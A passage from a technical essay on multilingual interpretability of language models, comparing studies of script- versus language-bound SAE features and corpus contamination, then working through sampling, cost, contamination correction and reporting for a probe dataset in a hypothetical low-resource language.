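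The 98% rule is a good safeguard for Korean, because a feature that responded only to the style of PAWS-X would not activate on many of the FLORES+ sentences, which make up about half of the Korean examples. Italian and Portuguese have no second genre, so the rule can't distinguish a feature of the language from one that responds to FLORES+ sentences in that language.

### Whether features follow the script

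Text can also be in the right language but in a form that hardly anyone writes. Verma and colleagues took parallel sentences from FLORES+, used software to convert those in non-Latin scripts into Latin letters, and selected language-associated neurons and features separately for each version. In Llama 3.2 1B, the sets for native-script and romanised text typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3. The romanised sets also barely overlapped with the English ones. The pattern was similar in models with eight and nine billion parameters, even though these could translate romanised text reasonably well. Verma and colleagues conclude that such features depend mainly on the script rather than the language.

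They also shuffled the words in each sentence, which keeps the script but destroys the word order. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the similarity often stayed above 0.7. This control shows that an unstable selection method can't explain all of the drop caused by romanisation.

Results from Serbian seem to contradict their conclusion. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared 30 Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic across five Gemma 3 models. The two versions of a sentence have no tokens in common, yet their active features had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. The difference grew with model size, from 0.50 versus 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.65 versus 0.21 in the largest. Karne's later, larger study, described in the previous section, found results in the same direction.

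Both sets of results could be correct, because the studies measured different things.

The most important difference is probably which features the studies compared. Verma and colleagues looked only at features that mark a language, whereas Karne counted every feature active on the last token. Suppose a sentence activates 100 features, 80 that respond to its meaning and 20 that respond to its written form, and a change of script replaces only the 20. The Jaccard similarity is 80/120, or 0.67, across all features, but 0 across the form features alone. The same model and sentences could therefore produce both a high and a low figure.

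The romanised text is also artificial. A letter-by-letter converter turns the Hindi word for "I" into *maiṁ*, and removing the accent mark gives *maim*. People who type Hindi in Latin letters usually write *main* or *mai*. Serbian occurs naturally in both scripts, sometimes on the same page. Such mixing may make a model's representations of the two scripts more similar. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese and found that text mixing the languages made the representations of parallel sentences more similar, particularly across scripts.

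Verma and colleagues argue that a lack of data can't be the explanation, because the larger models can translate. This ability shows that the models can read romanised text, but a model could understand an unusual spelling without having learned any features that mark it as Hindi.

Verma and colleagues reran the whole selection with all the non-Latin languages romanised, so the comparison languages changed too. Hindi and Urdu are very similar in everyday speech but normally use different scripts. Once both are in Latin letters, a feature that is active on one is likely to be active on the other, which can change whether it counts as a Hindi feature. Verma and colleagues reduce this problem by also reporting features shared among a few languages, but it could still lower the overlap.

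The Jaccard figures also have different baselines. In Karne's data, 0.28 is the overlap between two unrelated sentences, so it indicates no special similarity. Verma and colleagues compare sets selected from whole corpora, where a value just below 0.3 includes real overlap. Thresholds make these sets less stable. A feature that is active in 98.1% of native examples and 97.9% of romanised ones is in one set and missing from the other, although its behaviour has barely changed.

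The SAEs may also contribute to the low overlap. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent other languages' features weakly. The SAEs for Gemma 2 were trained mainly on English, and those for Llama 3.2 1B mainly on five European languages, whereas Karne's were trained on more multilingual text. But Verma and colleagues found the same low overlap in raw neurons, so the SAEs can't be the main reason.

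To settle this, someone could apply SAE-LAPE to both Serbian scripts and count all active features on Hindi text that people romanised themselves. If Serbian's language-associated features also changed with the script, the choice of features would explain most of the disagreement. If they didn't, the artificial text would be a more likely cause.

Script-bound neurons seem to help determine which language Llama 3.2 1B writes, which is compatible with other features carrying the meaning across scripts. When Verma and colleagues replaced the values of neurons selected only for native Hindi with their average values on English, the model started writing fluent English. Replacing the neurons selected for both scripts had little effect.

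### Whether cross-lingual ability needs shared data

Contamination in a model's training text can also affect conclusions. Around 2020, several studies found that models supposedly trained only on English did surprisingly well in other languages. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) showed that the training data for these models included other languages. The "English" corpora it examined contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. These made up only 0.78% of the training data for the model RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5.

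In tests on more than 50 languages, RoBERTa was better at recognising parts of speech in languages that had more text leak into its training data (a correlation of 0.59 for the base model and 0.67 for the large one). For T5 the correlation was only 0.13. Blevins and Zettlemoyer think this is partly because T5's tokeniser replaces many non-Latin characters with a placeholder.

These are correlations, and languages with more leaked text may be easier for an English model in other ways. Similarity to English grammar predicted performance less well than the amount of text did, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest retraining the models on verified English text as a direct test.

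Their estimates also depend on a language identifier. They read 200 lines per corpus that the identifier had labelled as non-English. In a corpus of stories, 55 of these lines were in English and 22 contained no language, so more than a third of the labels were wrong. In C4, the web corpus used for T5, four were wrong. This check can't show how many non-English lines the identifier missed.

The models are now obsolete, and most current ones are deliberately trained on many languages. But the study still shows that a corpus's name is not enough evidence to call a model monolingual.

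Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took this warning into account in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They studied separate small models for nine languages, each trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text in its own language. They gave the models parallel sentences and measured how similarly two models represented them, on a scale from 0 to 1. For FLORES sentences, the average similarity was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences in one language were shuffled.

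A single rotation, fitted on parallel sentences, could then convert one model's activations into another's. For 88.7% of the test sentences, the converted activation was closest to that of the correct translation. Zhou and colleagues also inserted converted English activations into the German model as it completed a sentence about a country's capital. This made the capital of the country in the English prompt more likely in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random activations and 98% for the German model's own activations.

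To check for leaked English, GlotLID was run on 5,000 lines from each training corpus. English made up at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora of the main analysis, or roughly one megabyte per model. The smallest models in the study were trained on five megabytes, and their alignment was much weaker. With sampling error, the true rate of English could be as high as about 0.23%, or 2.3 megabytes, which is still less than five. Leaked English therefore seems unlikely to explain the main result.

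The same argument doesn't work for all of the low-resource languages that Zhou and colleagues added later. The Swahili corpus was 1.54% English, or about 15 megabytes, which is more text than some of the study's smaller models were trained on in total. The Tagalog and Amharic corpora contained about eight and six megabytes of English. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these corpora are noisier. Since the cleaner corpora produced similar results, the leaked English probably isn't the main cause of the results in these languages either, but the audit can't rule out that it contributed.

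An audit of whole lines also misses English words and phrases inside lines that are mostly in another language. This could matter because Blevins and Zettlemoyer found many lines in their corpora that mixed English with another language. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) calls such mixing a largely overlooked problem in research on cross-lingual transfer, and filters its training sentences by the mix of languages in their tokens.

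The effect of a small amount of mixed-language text seems to depend on the task. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that translation depends critically on bilingual documents that make up less than 2% of the training data, while other cross-lingual tasks barely change without them. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), swapping English and Arabic words in up to 60% of documents produced no sign that the model shared knowledge between the languages. Rooryck and colleagues found that representations of different languages were closer after training on mixed text, but similar representations don't guarantee that a fact learned in one language is available in the other.

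The results of Zhou and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Blevins and Zettlemoyer. Separate models can arrange meanings in similar ways without any shared text, but a researcher still needs parallel sentences to find the rotation between them. An English model that has never seen Swahili has no parallel sentences to connect the two languages. The similar structure may be one reason a small amount of leaked text has a large effect, although neither study tests this.

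### Conclusions from parallel text and from labelled corpora

Parallel texts match in content and are usually in the right language. Labelled corpora offer neither guarantee.

| Claim | Text used to test it | Main risk from bad text |
|---|---|---|
| Many active features survive a change of script (Karne) | The same Serbian sentences in two scripts | Few sentences in the first study |
| Language-associated features follow the script (Verma and colleagues) | Parallel sentences, romanised by software | Unnatural spelling |
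| Separately trained models arrange meanings similarly (Zhou and colleagues) | Parallel sentences, with web corpora for training | Leaked English in the low-resource corpora |
| 540 features are language-specific (Andrylie and colleagues) | Curated and partly parallel text | Different genres for different languages |
| Some neurons serve one language (Tang and colleagues) | A Wikipedia edition for each language | Foreign text and different topics |
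| Leaked text helps English models with other languages (Blevins and Zettlemoyer) | Training corpora sorted by a language identifier | Misidentified lines |

The evidence that languages share concepts comes mostly from parallel text, so contamination is a minor threat to it. Qian and Scherrer (2026) report one of the more careful tests in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the activation from a different sentence.

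When the successful run was producing English, copying an activation at layer 16 switched the output to English equally well whichever sentence the activation came from, so the activation carried the language but not yet the content. From layer 17, an activation from the matching sentence worked better. On reading questions in several languages, accuracy rose to 71% with an activation from the same question, compared with 26% with one from another question. The content must therefore have been in a form the model could use in a different language.

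Qian and Scherrer also found a limit to counting features that is unrelated to text quality. The early switch to English behaved like a single direction in the activations, but no set of SAE features could reproduce its effect. Later in the network, SAE features clearly distinguished related languages, yet changing the activation at that position didn't change the output language. Even without errors from bad text, a list of language-specific features could therefore include some that don't control the output language at the position tested and omit a signal that does.

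Bad text is more likely to distort counts of the features a low-resource language has, or shares with a larger language, when those counts come from labelled web corpora. Repeating the count on parallel sentences would show whether the result holds, but only for the kind of writing they contain. Parallel sentences also can't show how often a feature is active in ordinary Swahili. Measuring that requires text that Swahili speakers wrote for their own purposes, which usually has to come from the same web corpora.

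## Building, correcting and reporting a probe dataset

Suppose the small language K from the contamination example has a northern and a southern variety. Northerners write it in Latin letters. Southerners learn Cyrillic at school but use Latin letters on their phones. A researcher has 60,000 passages of web text tagged as K, each 256 tokens long. She wants to publish labels for 540 features of a language model, along with an estimate of how accurate the labels are on what K's speakers write online.

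A speaker reads 200 random passages. Ninety are in the larger language H, 70 are bot-written stubs and 40 are usable. The corpus should therefore contain about 12,000 usable passages (95% interval 9,000 to 16,000). Suppose 12,000 remain after the researcher filters by language and removes the templates.

### Strata and quotas

Most of the remaining passages are northern news, so a random sample would contain very few southern posts. To avoid this, the researcher uses stratified sampling, dividing the text into groups called strata and drawing a set number of passages from each. The shares below are rough and come from asking a few dozen speakers what they wrote online in the past week.

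| Stratum | Share of what speakers write online | Usable passages found | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern news, Latin script | 20% | 8,400 | 300 |
| Northern scripture, Latin script | 5% | 2,700 | 300 |
| Northern posts, Latin script | 40% | 600 | 300 |
| Southern posts, Latin script | 25% | 300 | 300 |
| Southern official writing, Cyrillic | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Dividing a dataset by two language varieties, two scripts, four registers and ten websites would make 160 strata, nearly all of them empty. Keeping only the divisions likely to affect the result is more practical. A cap on each website, such as 10% of a stratum, can stop one source from dominating.

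The equal quotas make the results for each stratum about equally precise. Proportional quotas would usually give a better overall estimate but leave too little text to check the smaller strata. Within each stratum, the researcher uses 200 passages to find examples and keeps 100 for scoring. A feature active on 5% of passages will be active on about ten of the 200, just enough for a label, and on about five of the 100, too few to score one feature. Averages over many features would still be useful. For rarer features, the researcher can search the unused news and scripture and record where the examples came from.

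Setting the length of examples in words or characters is better than setting it in tokens, because passages with the same number of tokens can contain very different amounts of text. Tokenisers split words into more pieces in languages that were rare in the text used to build their vocabulary. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 languages on parallel text. With the Qwen3 tokeniser, Odia, a language of eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, and Hindi needed over four times as many. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Bangla, Hindi and Urdu need three to four times as many tokens as English, with large differences between models. At the Odia rate, a 32-token example contains about as much text as three tokens of English, so the labelling model would get only two or three words.

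### Examples from every stratum

For each feature, each stratum supplies ten examples, five of the strongest and five from the middle of the feature's range. This prevents the examples from all coming from northern news, as they could if the researcher took the 40 strongest passages regardless of stratum. The labelling model receives all 40 examples, grouped by stratum, and writes one label. If no single description fits all the groups, it can write separate ones.

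Other methods sample weak activations more finely. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling across a feature's whole activation range as typical. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins and samples 100 activations, weighting each by $1/n^{0.9}$, where $n$ is the number of activations in its bin. A bin with 10,000 activations then has only about twice the total weight of a bin with ten. With ten active passages per stratum, K has too little text for 20 bins, so two bands are more realistic.

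Nobody seems to have tested whether examples stratified in this way produce better labels for a low-resource language. Karne suggests drawing top examples from several languages but leaves the test to future work.

### What each choice costs

Andrylie and colleagues spent about $5 labelling their 540 features and $45 scoring the labels, or roughly one cent per feature for labelling and eight cents for scoring. They gave the labelling model 40 examples per feature and scored each label on 100 passages by both detection and fuzzing. The table scales these prices to K.

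| Choice | Cost for 540 features |
|---|---|
| One label per feature from 40 examples, stratified or not | $5 |
| Scoring on 100 passages in total | $45 |
| Scoring on 100 passages in each of four strata | $180 |
| Separate labels for each stratum, with 40 examples each | $20 instead of $5 |
| Three independent rounds of single labels and stratified scores | $555 |

Choosing the examples more carefully costs almost nothing, but scoring each stratum separately is expensive. Splitting the original 100 passages among the four strata would cost nothing extra, but with only 25 passages in each stratum, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 75% is about 17 percentage points, compared with 8 for 100 passages. Leaving out fuzzing, the less reliable of the two scoring methods, would save about half the scoring cost if both methods cost about the same.

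If K needs four times as many tokens as English, giving the labelling model the same amount of text could multiply every cost in the table by up to four.

Speakers' time will probably cost more than the computing. Karne paid native speakers $125 to $200 to check 200 sentence pairs. At the same price per item, having a speaker read the 400 scoring passages would cost $250 to $400, and probably more because the passages are longer than sentence pairs. Reading all 1,200 passages would cost three times as much. To limit the cost, the speaker should read every scoring passage but only a sample of the others, because an error in the scoring set affects the evaluation of every label.

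### Weighting the strata

Suppose the speaker also marks which passages contain the labelled concepts, for a sample of the labels. The average miss rate is 20% in northern news, 30% in scripture, 40% in northern posts and 55% in southern posts. To estimate the overall rate, the researcher multiplies each stratum's result by its share and adds the products:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_s W_s\,R_s,$$

where $W_s$ is the share of stratum $s$ and $R_s$ is its result. For the four strata with text, the sum is

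$$0.20(0.20) + 0.05(0.30) + 0.40(0.40) + 0.25(0.55) = 0.3525.$$

These strata make up only 90% of the target, so their average miss rate is 0.3525/0.90, or 39%. The unweighted miss rate across all 12,000 passages is 24%, because 70% of them are northern news.

Moderate errors in the shares change the sum only slightly. If southern posts made up 15% of the target instead of 25%, and northern posts 50%, the sum would fall by 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.40), or 1.5 percentage points. For a miss rate, the weights should strictly be each stratum's share of the passages that contain the concept. These equal the shares in the table only if the concept is equally common in every stratum.

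Weighting cannot correct for the missing Cyrillic stratum, because there is no result to multiply by its 10% share. As in the earlier example of an untested variety, the researcher can only give a range for the overall rate, here 35% to 45%. Reporting 39% for all of K would assume that the missing stratum behaves like the average of the others, which nothing in the data supports. A stratum with very few passages causes a similar problem. If the southern result came from three passages, a different result on one of them would change the overall estimate by eight percentage points.

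The researcher could convert southern posts into Cyrillic to learn something about the script, but they would still be posts, not official writing. Scanning a few school or government documents would be better.

### Correcting for known contamination

When a corpus contains some text in H and the researcher knows how much, it is possible to correct an activation rate instead of cleaning the text. Rearranging the mixing formula from the previous section gives

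$$p_K = \frac{p_K^{\text{measured}} - m\,p_H}{1-m}.$$

In that section's example, a feature with a true rate of 0.60 in K and 0.02 in H had a measured rate of 0.078 at 90% contamination. The formula recovers the true rate:

$$\frac{0.078 - 0.90 \times 0.02}{0.10} = 0.60.$$

But if the audit had put $m$ at 0.88, the answer would have been 0.50. At 0.95 it would be 1.18, which is impossible.

The correction is this sensitive because it divides by the small share of text that really is in K. A small error in $m$ changes the corrected rate by about $(p_K - p_H)/(1-m)$ times that error, which here is 5.8 percentage points for every percentage point of error in $m$.

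| Passages in H, out of 200 | 95% interval for $m$ | Corrected rate across that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | 2.7–9.0% | 0.59–0.63 |
| 180 (90%) | 85–93% | 0.41–0.90 |

The correction therefore works well for light contamination, but heavy contamination requires new text. In the formula, $m$ must be a share of tokens, because the rates are per token, and $p_H$ must come from the same kind of H text that got into the corpus. If the contaminating pages are all menus, a rate from H newspapers could be wrong.

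Even a perfect correction applies only to averages. If eight of a feature's ten top examples are in H, the formula can't supply the missing K examples, so labeling the feature still requires clean text.

### Labels from a feature's outputs

Some labelling methods rely less on a probe dataset. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, base labels on what a feature makes the model more likely to write. One of their methods, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction $v$ by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into scores for output tokens:

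$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v).$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $w$ has one value for every token in the vocabulary. A labelling model then describes what the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values have in common, and the whole process requires no text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short prompts, and it records which tokens' scores change most. The method needs some text, which they took from the Pile, but the text doesn't have to activate the feature.

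They tested the labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the feature was more active on the first five. In the output test, the model wrote text with the feature amplified, and a judge had to tell this text apart from two sets written with other features amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 SAE features, labels from top-activating examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. On the input test, labels combining the two output methods scored 53.1%, and labels from top examples scored 3.5 points higher. Combining top examples with VocabProj raised the input score to 66.9%.

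These methods can also help with features that the probe text never activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features for which Neuronpedia had no activations and built prompts from their top and bottom tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the model's main stream of activations and 9.1% of those in its MLP layers (the blocks between attention steps). A feature may therefore be inactive only because the probe text lacks suitable input. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token, so they don't show what the features do in ordinary text.

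### Labels from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use a feature's weights, comparing its decoder direction with the output tokens, as VocabProj does, and its encoder direction with the model's input tokens. The encoder comparison shows which tokens are likely to activate the feature.

A feature counts as semantic if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if a few tokens have much higher scores than the rest. By these criteria, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic on the output side. The exact percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. Still, in 88–100% of pairs of comparable features, switching off the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off the non-semantic one did.

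WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, collects candidate tokens from the weights and from connected features in earlier layers, then runs the model and keeps only the input tokens that activate the feature. They report that its descriptions match or beat those from activation-based methods for features that respond to particular tokens. It doesn't produce stable descriptions of features that depend on context. For those, the companion method CircuitLens goes back to example passages but hides the words that didn't contribute to the activation. This could help with K, where examples are scarce, because each one would contain less distracting text.

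### Where the vocabulary is in fragments

These methods work less well in low-resource languages, where they are most needed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their labels can only describe what the tokens in the vocabulary can express. If the model splits most K words into two-letter pieces, a feature for the K word for "harvest" may promote pieces that also occur in hundreds of other words. Tokenisers often split even single characters into bytes when a script is rare in the training data, which would make the list of promoted tokens unreadable.

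Another problem is that Liu and Deng's spelling test would reject a feature that promoted the same word in ten different scripts, even though its meaning was clear. One feature that passed all three of their tests promotes "your" in several English forms, along with equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean, and the English variants help it pass the spelling test.

The lists also tend to be in English. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for features that separate slang from literal uses of the same words in English, Hebrew and Russian. Features that did so only in Hebrew or Russian often still promoted English tokens. Andrylie and colleagues found that language-specific features in early layers mapped to generic tokens, often in English or several languages, while features in later layers mapped more to tokens in the right language. *The Latin Substrate* (2026)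 warns that reading a model's intermediate activations through its output vocabulary can be unreliable, especially in early layers.

An English token list may still identify the right concept. Kialy and colleagues found ten features at one layer that ranked among the best slang features in all three languages. About half the shared features they examined had readable token lists, with words such as "dudes" and "vibes". Amplifying the ten together also made the model's writing less formal in six languages that weren't used to choose them. The correlation between the strength of the amplification and formality was −0.44 in Amharic and −0.33 in Georgian, but a language model judged the formality, and no speaker checked the scores for these two languages. So for K, an English token list is worth using as a hypothesis about the concept, but it doesn't show whether the feature is active on K text.

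Readable lists for such languages may eventually be possible. Mehta and colleagues found that models often reassemble fragmented words internally. In one example, a model given the pieces "L", "ay" and "la" represented "Lay" by its first layer and "Layla" by its fifth. They turned such words into new vocabulary items using as few as 1,000 text sequences per language. Comparing features with these items might produce whole K words instead of pieces. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the 1,000 sequences would need the same checks as any other probe dataset.

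### Checking and reporting the result

Van der Ben and colleagues propose running a Stability Check before interpreting the scores. The researcher repeats the labelling and scoring several times, changing only one thing, by default the random draw of examples. This draw is easy to vary and often the largest source of instability. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the best-scoring features from different runs overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a wrong label can get the same high score every time.

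The check can fail only because the tests are too small. Suppose the labels' true accuracies average 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Random error alone would lower the ICC to about 0.25 with 25 test passages per label, and to about 0.57 with 100. Small strata can also make the results for K look too stable, because if a feature is active on only ten southern passages, every draw of ten contains the same ones.

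Van der Ben and colleagues also give a five-item reporting checklist, but it doesn't cover language, script or variety. The table adds those and several other items, with invented entries for K.

| Field | Origin | Entry for K |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Original checklist | Filtered web crawl; 1,200 of 12,000 usable passages |
| Sampling | Original checklist | 40 examples per label, ten per stratum, half strongest and half mid-range |
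| Draws | Original checklist | Three |
| Labelling model | Original checklist | Name and version |
| Stability | Original checklist | Detection ICC 0.57; top-ten overlap 3 times chance |
| Language | Added | K; H removed |
| Script | Added | Latin only; Cyrillic untested |
| Variety | Added | 75% northern, 25% southern |
| Audit result | Added | 20% of raw passages usable (15–26%); one speaker, 200 passages |
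| Contamination rate | Added | 45% before filtering; 1% after (0.3–4%) |
| Miss rate by language | Added | English 10%; K 20–55% by stratum, unknown in Cyrillic |
| SAE reconstruction | Added | Error on K text and on English text |

We include the last row because Qian and Scherrer point out that changing an SAE's features cannot affect the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If that part is much larger for K than for English, even accurate labels will describe less of what the model does with K.

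Users will mostly see the label and not the table, so the most important limits should appear next to the label, as in "harvest; tested in English and Latin-script K".

### An experiment with graded contamination

The Cebuano comparison suggested earlier would show whether cleaning one corpus improves its labels. A second experiment could measure how much bad text a probe dataset can tolerate by adding known amounts of it to clean text. This requires a language with plenty of good text, so that the researcher can imitate scarcity. Basque would work, with Spanish as the bad text.

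1. Have speakers approve a clean corpus and about 500 held-out passages from other sources.
2. Choose 540 features using only the clean corpus. Each should be active on at least 10% of its passages, so that the held-out set has about 50 active passages per feature.
3. Build probe datasets of equal size in which Spanish makes up 0, 5, 20, 50 or 90% of the text. Match its genres to those of the Basque text, so that only the language changes.
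4. Do the same with Basque template articles. The two series share the 0% dataset, so there are nine datasets in total.
5. Add four smaller datasets with only the clean text that remains at each level. Without them, a drop at 90% could be due to having a tenth as much good text.
6. Write new labels from each dataset, using the same labelling model and the usual top-activating examples. Score them all on the same held-out passages, and repeat with three draws of each dataset.

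Thirteen datasets with three draws each require 39 rounds of labelling and scoring, which would cost $1,950 at $50 per round, plus the speakers' time. If the change in accuracy from clean to contaminated text had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across features, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the experiment could detect quite small effects.

Boilerplate and Spanish text may damage labels in different ways. In the earlier calculation, a template in 1% of the passages took seven of the top ten places, so boilerplate could ruin some labels even at 5%. Spanish text might do little harm to the labels of features that respond to the same meaning in both languages, because a label based on Spanish examples could be correct for Basque too. It would probably do more harm to labels for Basque grammar. Results for shared and language-specific features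 should therefore be reported separately. Rare features may be the most vulnerable, but testing them would require a much larger held-out set.

If accuracy barely fell at contamination levels below 20%, most researchers could skip the expensive cleaning and spend the money on scoring. If it fell sharply at 5%, the next step would be to clean, stratify and relabel the two worst datasets. Three draws of each would cost another $300 and show how much of the lost accuracy this procedure recovers.
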